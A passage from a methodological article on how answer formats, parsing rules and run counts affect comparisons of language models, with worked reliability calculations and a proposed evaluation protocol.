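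Some failures depended on limits he had chosen himself. Most of Sonnet 4.6's overlong answers exceeded the limits only slightly, such as notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When he checked the same stored answers against higher limits, its failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. Under the original limit, a model that happened to write 240-character notes would have looked more reliable for no important reason.

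Amit Verma describes his results as differences between setups and does "not attribute them to model capability alone", because the models' test conditions varied. On one question set, all nine models had the same 50 questions, schema, prompt and number of retries. But four ran at a temperature of zero, and the other five used their providers' defaults because they didn't accept that setting. Only the Anthropic models had a limit on output tokens, he collected the data over three weeks, and some models answered the same questions more times than others.

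### Failures that look like choices

A parsing rule can also make a format failure look like a preference. In Parikh's one-word test, the software took the last word of the reply if it couldn't find an answer in the requested format. The Granite model wrote valid CSV only about 1% of the time, so the software nearly always used the last word. These words were so unusual that Granite seemed to become 1.49 bits more distinctive in CSV. That apparent gain is larger than the largest real change in the JSON test, DeepSeek-V3.2's drop of 1.31 bits.

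The usual check would have missed this error because, with the backup rule, at least 99% of each model's replies in every format produced a word to score, including Granite's in CSV. Parikh caught it by separately counting the replies that were in a valid format, and then compared only the models that got the format right at least 90% of the time. For CSV, that left 39 of the 44 models.

In one of Luv Verma's tests, a similar error made a model look restrained. Models received requests that none of their tools could help with, so the right response was to call no tool. Mistral-7B did this 46% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 79% and Qwen3-8B 91.5%. A fourth model scored 97.5%, but it wrote its tool calls in a format the software couldn't read, and the software counted every unreadable call as a decision not to call a tool. Verma left this model out of his comparison.

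Missing answers can cause the same problem. Luv Verma first measured Qwen3-8B's freeform accuracy on school mathematics at 27.2%. He knew that the model normally scores about 92%, so he looked for a fault and found that he had left thinking mode on. Many replies had reached the token limit before giving an answer, and the scoring program had marked them wrong. When he turned thinking mode off, the score returned to normal.

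If poker software folded whenever an answer was missing, a model that ran out of tokens on a quarter of its hands would look very cautious. The fold rate wouldn't alert a researcher to the error, because nobody knows how often a model should fold.

### What to publish about invalid answers

Readers can check for these errors if researchers publish a few figures for each model and format:

- the share of first answers that were valid before any repair
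- the share that each repair or default changed, and what it changed them from and to
- the number of retries, and the share of answers still invalid after the last one
- the share of answers that reached the token limit
- the share with no usable decision, in total and for each type of situation

The last breakdown matters because failures cluster. If a model writes an illegal CHECK in 3% of all its decisions but faces a bet in 30% of them, the rule for handling it affects 10% of its decisions when facing a bet. Publishing the raw answers also lets other researchers apply different rules. Amit Verma published the raw answers from his study, and they are enough to reproduce all of his validity results.

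### Worst-case bounds

Researchers can put the same kind of bounds on the effect of unusable answers as on the effect of masking. A model's true folding rate is at least its share of valid folds, and at most that share plus its share of unusable answers.

Suppose models A and B again face 1,000 bets each. Model A gives 480 valid folds and 20 unusable answers, so its folding rate is between 48% and 50%. Model B gives 410 valid folds and 90 unusable answers, so its rate is between 41% and 50%.

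| How the researcher counts unusable answers | A folds | B folds | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None are folds | 48% | 41% | +7 points |
| All are folds | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Drop them | 49.0% | 45.1% | +3.9 points |
| Only A's are folds (one extreme) | 50% | 41% | +9 points |
| Only B's are folds (the other extreme) | 48% | 50% | −2 points |

The data can't show which model folds more. A's lead in valid folds is 7 points, but 9% of B's answers are unusable, and A is certain to fold more only if its lead is larger than that share. If B had given only 300 valid folds, the lead would be 18 points, and A would fold more often however the researcher counted the unusable answers.

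Reading the unusable answers can narrow the range. If 60 of B's 90 unusable answers are clearly "call" in broken JSON, B's folding rate is between 41% and 44%, and A's is 4 to 9 points higher. The person reading the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them.

The bounds account for the unusable answers but not for chance. With 1,000 independent hands per model, chance could move the difference by a little over 4 points in either direction, so even the narrower range doesn't rule out a tie.

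The same method works for average marks. On TriEx's scale from 1 to 5, losing 5% of a model's marks would leave a 0.2-point range of possible averages, which is wider than the 0.14-point gap between DeepSeek and Qwen at the top of the table.

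## Testing several models in several formats

A crossed design can separate a general difference between models from one that is specific to a format. Every model answers the same items in every format, and the researcher repeats each combination. For poker, six models might each play 200 hands in four formats, three times each, for 14,400 decisions. Every format uses the same hands, so an unusual set of hands can't favor one format over another.

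Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, ran a large experiment of this kind, though without repeats. Twelve open-weight models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups. The setups differed in the order of the options, the labels and wording, and whether the software read the model's written answer or compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. Gemma 4 31B scored 31% in one setup and 89% in another. On average, the other setups reversed the order of about 29% of model pairs relative to a reference setup. Changing the option labels from letters to digits moved first place from Gemma to Qwen3-14B in all six option orders. Parupudi didn't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so parsing may account for some of these changes.

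Parupudi also argues that the data don't support ranking neighboring models. On questions where each neighbor was either right in all 26 setups or wrong in all 26, the two were practically tied. But this method excludes questions where one model knows the answer and the other guesses, because the guessing model will be right in some setups and wrong in others. Those questions are good evidence that the first model knows more.

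### Splitting a score into parts

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how well a score would hold under other conditions the tester considers equally acceptable. Kishore (2026), in the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply it when language models grade learners' written English. There, the learners' texts are being measured, and the grading models are a source of error. In a comparison of models, the models are being measured, and the formats, items and runs are the conditions that could have been different. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, takes the same approach to benchmarks graded by language models.

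Let X be the result for one model, format, item and run. In a mathematics test, X is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In poker, it could be 1 for a fold and 0 for anything else. The theory writes X as a sum:

X = μ + M + F + I + MF + MI + FI + MFI + R

Here μ is the overall average, and M, F and I are the amounts by which a particular model, format and item raise or lower it. MF is the model-format interaction. MI covers a model's unusual results on particular items, and FI covers items that a format makes easier or harder for every model. MFI is the effect specific to one combination of model, format and item, and R is the variation from run to run.

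Each effect has a variance, written σ², which measures how widely it spreads around zero. F, I and FI shift every model equally, so they don't affect the ranking. The other effects do. With n_f formats, n_i items and n_r runs, the coefficient for ranking models is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MF/n_f + σ²_MI/n_i + σ²_MFI/(n_f n_i) + σ²_R/(n_f n_i n_r))

A value near 1 means a new set of formats, items and runs would give the models nearly the same relative scores. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 0.8.

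The interaction term σ²_MF shrinks only when the researcher adds formats. In a test with one format, even unlimited items and runs can't raise the coefficient above σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MF). Anand measured the equivalent limit for grading models. On the benchmark MT-Bench, with a general scoring guide and one current grading model, the limit was 0.798, so no number of questions could bring the coefficient to 0.8. Five grading models could reach 0.8 with 30 questions. Anand didn't test answer formats, but the format interaction occupies the same place in the formula.

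Agreement between repeated runs of one setup can therefore overstate how reliable the results are. In Kishore's example, which uses simulated data, reruns of the same setup agreed at 0.93 on a standard scale. When differences between prompts and grading models also counted as error, the coefficient was 0.74 for a single run and rose only to 0.78 with five runs.

### A worked example

In Fan's small crossed design, four models answered the same 100 hard competition mathematics problems in freeform and in a long form written in JSON or XML. Each score is an average of three runs, except GPT-4o's score in XML.

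| Model | Freeform | JSON | XML | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 44.0 | 43.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 43.6 |
| Average | 74.1 | 54.9 | 56.3 | 61.8 |

Each score's leftover is the score minus the model's average, minus the format's average, plus the overall average. For Haiku in JSON, this is 52.5 − 66.6 − 54.9 + 61.8 = −7.2. Because the calculation treats each of the 12 scores as a single observation, the leftovers include the effects of items and runs as well as the interaction. The squares of the 12 leftovers add up to 461.2. Dividing that sum by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives an interaction-plus-error variance of 76.9.

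For the models, the squared distances of the four averages from 61.8 add up to 1,296.5. Multiplying by the three formats and dividing by 4 − 1 leaves this figure at 1,296.5. Some of that spread comes from the leftovers, so the model variance is (1,296.5 − 76.9) / 3 = 406.6. The coefficients are

one format: 406.6 / (406.6 + 76.9) = 0.84

three formats: 406.6 / (406.6 + 76.9/3) = 0.94

Most of the 76.9 is probably interaction, because the sampling variance of a percentage based on 100 questions is at most 25. That limit includes both the choice of questions and the noise of a single run.

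Both coefficients are above the usual threshold, yet GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rank differently in the two formats, with GPT-4o-mini 6.1 points ahead in freeform and 9.7 behind in JSON. The coefficients are high because Sonnet averages 45 points more than GPT-4o-mini, and gaps that large account for most of the model variance. For the two GPT models alone, the same calculation gives a model variance slightly below zero, which by convention counts as zero, so the coefficient is also zero.

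Anand found something similar with larger samples. When he restricted the comparison to ten leading models under several prompts, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four question sets.

The minimum detectable difference is more useful for comparing two models. Anand calculates it as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). For Fan's scores, it is about 24 points when using one format and 14 points when averaging over three. Sonnet's average lead over Haiku (22.5 points) and Haiku's lead over GPT-4o (18.9) exceed 14 points, but GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o-mini (4.1) doesn't.

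These estimates are rough because four models provide little evidence of how much models vary in general. A standard 95% interval for the coefficient of 0.84 runs from about 0.34 to 0.99.

The coefficient is also valid only if all the models answered in the same format. If a researcher compares one model's JSON score with another's freeform score from a different study, the variance between formats, 95.7 in this example, also counts as error, and the coefficient for one format falls from 0.84 to 0.70.

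### Whether a score means the same thing in each model

Models can rank in the same order in every format even if their ratings measure different things. For example, model A might rate the risk from opponents higher than model B does in prose, JSON and XML. But if A's ratings depend on the size of the bet and B's depend on the opponent's past behavior, a "high" rating means something different for each model.

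Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a standard definition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of scores, ξ is the trait, and g is the group a test-taker belongs to. Once the trait is known, the group should not help predict the score. If each model counts as a group, two equally cautious models should be equally likely to give each answer.

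A weaker requirement, metric invariance, is that each item tracks the trait equally strongly in every group. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested it on four models that answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as stand-ins for people whose demographic details they were given. Between any two models, 16 to 22 items differed significantly in how strongly they tracked their trait. So a one-point gap on a personality scale between two of these models may not reflect the same difference in personality as a one-point gap between two people simulated by the same model.

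Testing invariance across formats is harder. The usual method looks for items that work differently for groups of equal ability, so it needs a fair way to match groups by ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that this matching is ill-defined for versions of a benchmark in different languages, because language affects how well models do. Formats pose the same problem, since any score used to match two models comes from some format. Intervention tests like those proposed for TriEx partly avoid this problem, because they can show whether both models' risk ratings respond to the size of the bet.

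High agreement doesn't show that scores measure what they are meant to measure, either. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert observers, and combining their ratings worsened the match with pupils' learning gains. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated grading models, and none of the reliability figures revealed it. In a comparison of models, a bias that raises one model's scores equally in every format counts as a difference between models, so it can raise the coefficient.

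Two models can also have similar accuracy in each format while getting different questions right, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, and divided the number of items a model solved in all four formats by the number it solved in at least one. Before further training, GLM4-9B solved only 12% of the test items in all four. A poker study could report the share of hands on which a model makes the same choice in every format, next to its rerun baseline.

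### Choosing formats and deciding when to average

Researchers disagree about whether formats are interchangeable enough to average results across them. Kishore lists output format among the irrelevant features that can differ between equivalent prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires equivalent prompts to keep the same answer format. He recommends treating format as a separate factor, because changing it may alter how the software reads the answers or even what the test measures.

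One of Messing's own tests supports the stricter rule. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, four versions of a prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and differences connected with the prompt made up 2.7% of the error variance. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its replies were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%.

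Fan's scores support the same conclusion. Sonnet leads Haiku by 22.5 points on average, but the two nearly tie in freeform and are more than 30 points apart in both JSON and XML.

A poor choice of formats can also make results look more general than they are. With only the JSON and XML columns, the coefficient for a single format rises from 0.84 to 0.99. Both columns used the same long form, so their results nearly always agreed. Testing only those two formats would have hidden both the near-tie between the Claude models and GPT-4o-mini's lead in freeform.

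A better set of formats varies the features that might matter. It could include freeform answers, a short form, and a long form in more than one syntax. It also helps to include a control that has only some of a format's features, such as Fan's prose version of the long form or the square brackets in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*.

Researchers shouldn't rely on guessing which format is neutral. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested four prompt layouts and preregistered two predictions about how they would rank, neither of which held. The plain layout was the worst for Claude Haiku with a context of 128,000 tokens and the best for Claude Sonnet 5 with 512,000.

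Averaging scores across formats makes sense when the claim covers a range of formats and the models rank in the same order in each. The average then gives a more precise estimate of the gap between models. If the order changes from one format to another, that change is the main result, and the separate scores should come first.

A company that reports results only for the format its product uses treats that format as fixed rather than as a sample from many, so the interaction between model and format counts as part of what it wants to measure. Kishore treats grading models as fixed in the same way, which raises a coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher coefficient applies only to a narrower claim about those grading models. The equivalent claim for the company would be that one model does better in its product's format.

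### How many items and runs

The number of items and runs a study needs depends on whether the claim covers only the items tested or others like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the items tested benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions generalized accuracy. Rerunning the same items can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the researcher likes. An estimate of generalized accuracy is also uncertain because of the choice of items, and reruns cannot remove that uncertainty.

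Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both sources of uncertainty. Sixteen models wrote code for 99 problems with two prompts and five runs each. About 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs, so even unlimited runs would narrow the interval for a typical model's generalized accuracy by only 14%. The data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs in a pilot study, enough to estimate the noise between runs, and spending the rest of the budget on more problems.

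Scores vary far more between runs on some other tests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one setup 23 times on 95 tool-use tasks graded by a language model, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. They would vary about as much if a weighted coin toss decided each task in each run. If a second model's scores varied as much, a gap between single runs would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from noise, or about 7 points between averages of five runs. The grading model wrote new criteria each time, so the tested model caused only part of the variation.

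*ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results vary between runs even at temperature zero, so researchers still need to repeat each test. They also need to check that each repeat produces a new reply. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models had stored earlier replies, and 99.8% of the repeats initially returned an exact copy. Without a check, the grading models would have looked almost perfectly consistent.

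Using more questions makes a ranking more stable overall, but it may not settle first place. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts, not models, on different samples of questions. For the model Mistral on school mathematics, the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.67 with 50 questions to 0.88 with 200. Even with 200, two samples produced the same top prompt only 20% of the time. That figure is imprecise because there were only five samples, but it makes sense that first place would often change between samples when prompts, or models, perform almost equally well.

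*MGSM-Pro* (2026) ranked models on mathematics in several languages, with multiple versions of each question. Rankings from a single version were unstable. Four of the top ten models still changed places when the number of versions rose from three to five, but going from five to ten changed little.

Even with many test items, the setup can be the main source of uncertainty. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests 17 models on computer tasks using six harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). The published intervals accounted only for variation between reruns, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Once he included the interaction between models and harnesses, meaning that some models do better with particular harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The interaction had a standard deviation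 of 3.5 points, so two equally good models would typically differ by about 5 points on any one harness.

The same reasoning applies to the swap between Fan's two GPT models. The gap between them changed by 15.8 points from freeform to JSON, with a margin of about 6 points based on reruns, so the swap is reliable for these 100 problems. If each score had come from a separate sample of 100 problems, the margin would be about 19 points. Using the same problems throughout should reduce that margin, but we would need the results for each problem to calculate by how much. A study with several hundred problems would give a more reliable answer about mathematics in general.

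### A protocol

The table below gives a protocol for claiming that a difference between two models holds beyond a single format. "Tested" means that a study has carried out the step on language models and shown what it can reveal. No study has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim in advance, including the measure, the formats and the smallest gap that matters | Proposal | *Prompt Design at Scale* registered predictions about formats, not about gaps between models |
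| Include at least one freeform condition and structured formats that differ in length and syntax | Tested | Fan's freeform scores revealed a near-tie and a reversal |
| Use the same items in every format, with two or three runs in a pilot | Tested for code | Zhou and colleagues estimated item and run noise this way |
| Report every format separately, with its rate of invalid answers, before any average | Proposal | Parupudi recommends reporting the range of scores across setups |
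| Test the model-format interaction | Tested for mathematics and reasoning | Fan fitted a regression to individual answers |
| Predict the gap in an unseen format, then measure it | Proposal | Du and colleagues did this with unseen samples of questions, not formats |

The interaction test has to allow for answers being related. Fan used 4,772 answers to test whether JSON did more harm to models with lower accuracy on other hard tests. Treating every answer as independent gave a p-value of about 0.000004. Grouping the answers into the 16 combinations of model and benchmark raised it to 0.004, which is still good evidence. For a claim about two models, a simpler test is to calculate how much the gap between them changes between formats, then repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the items to see how much that change varies.

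The check on an unseen format works best if that format differs substantially from those already tested. A researcher who had tested Sonnet and Haiku only with the long form in JSON would have predicted a gap of 36 points in XML and found 31, which would have seemed to confirm the prediction. By averaging those two gaps, the researcher would then have predicted about 33 points for freeform answers, where the measured gap was 0.6.
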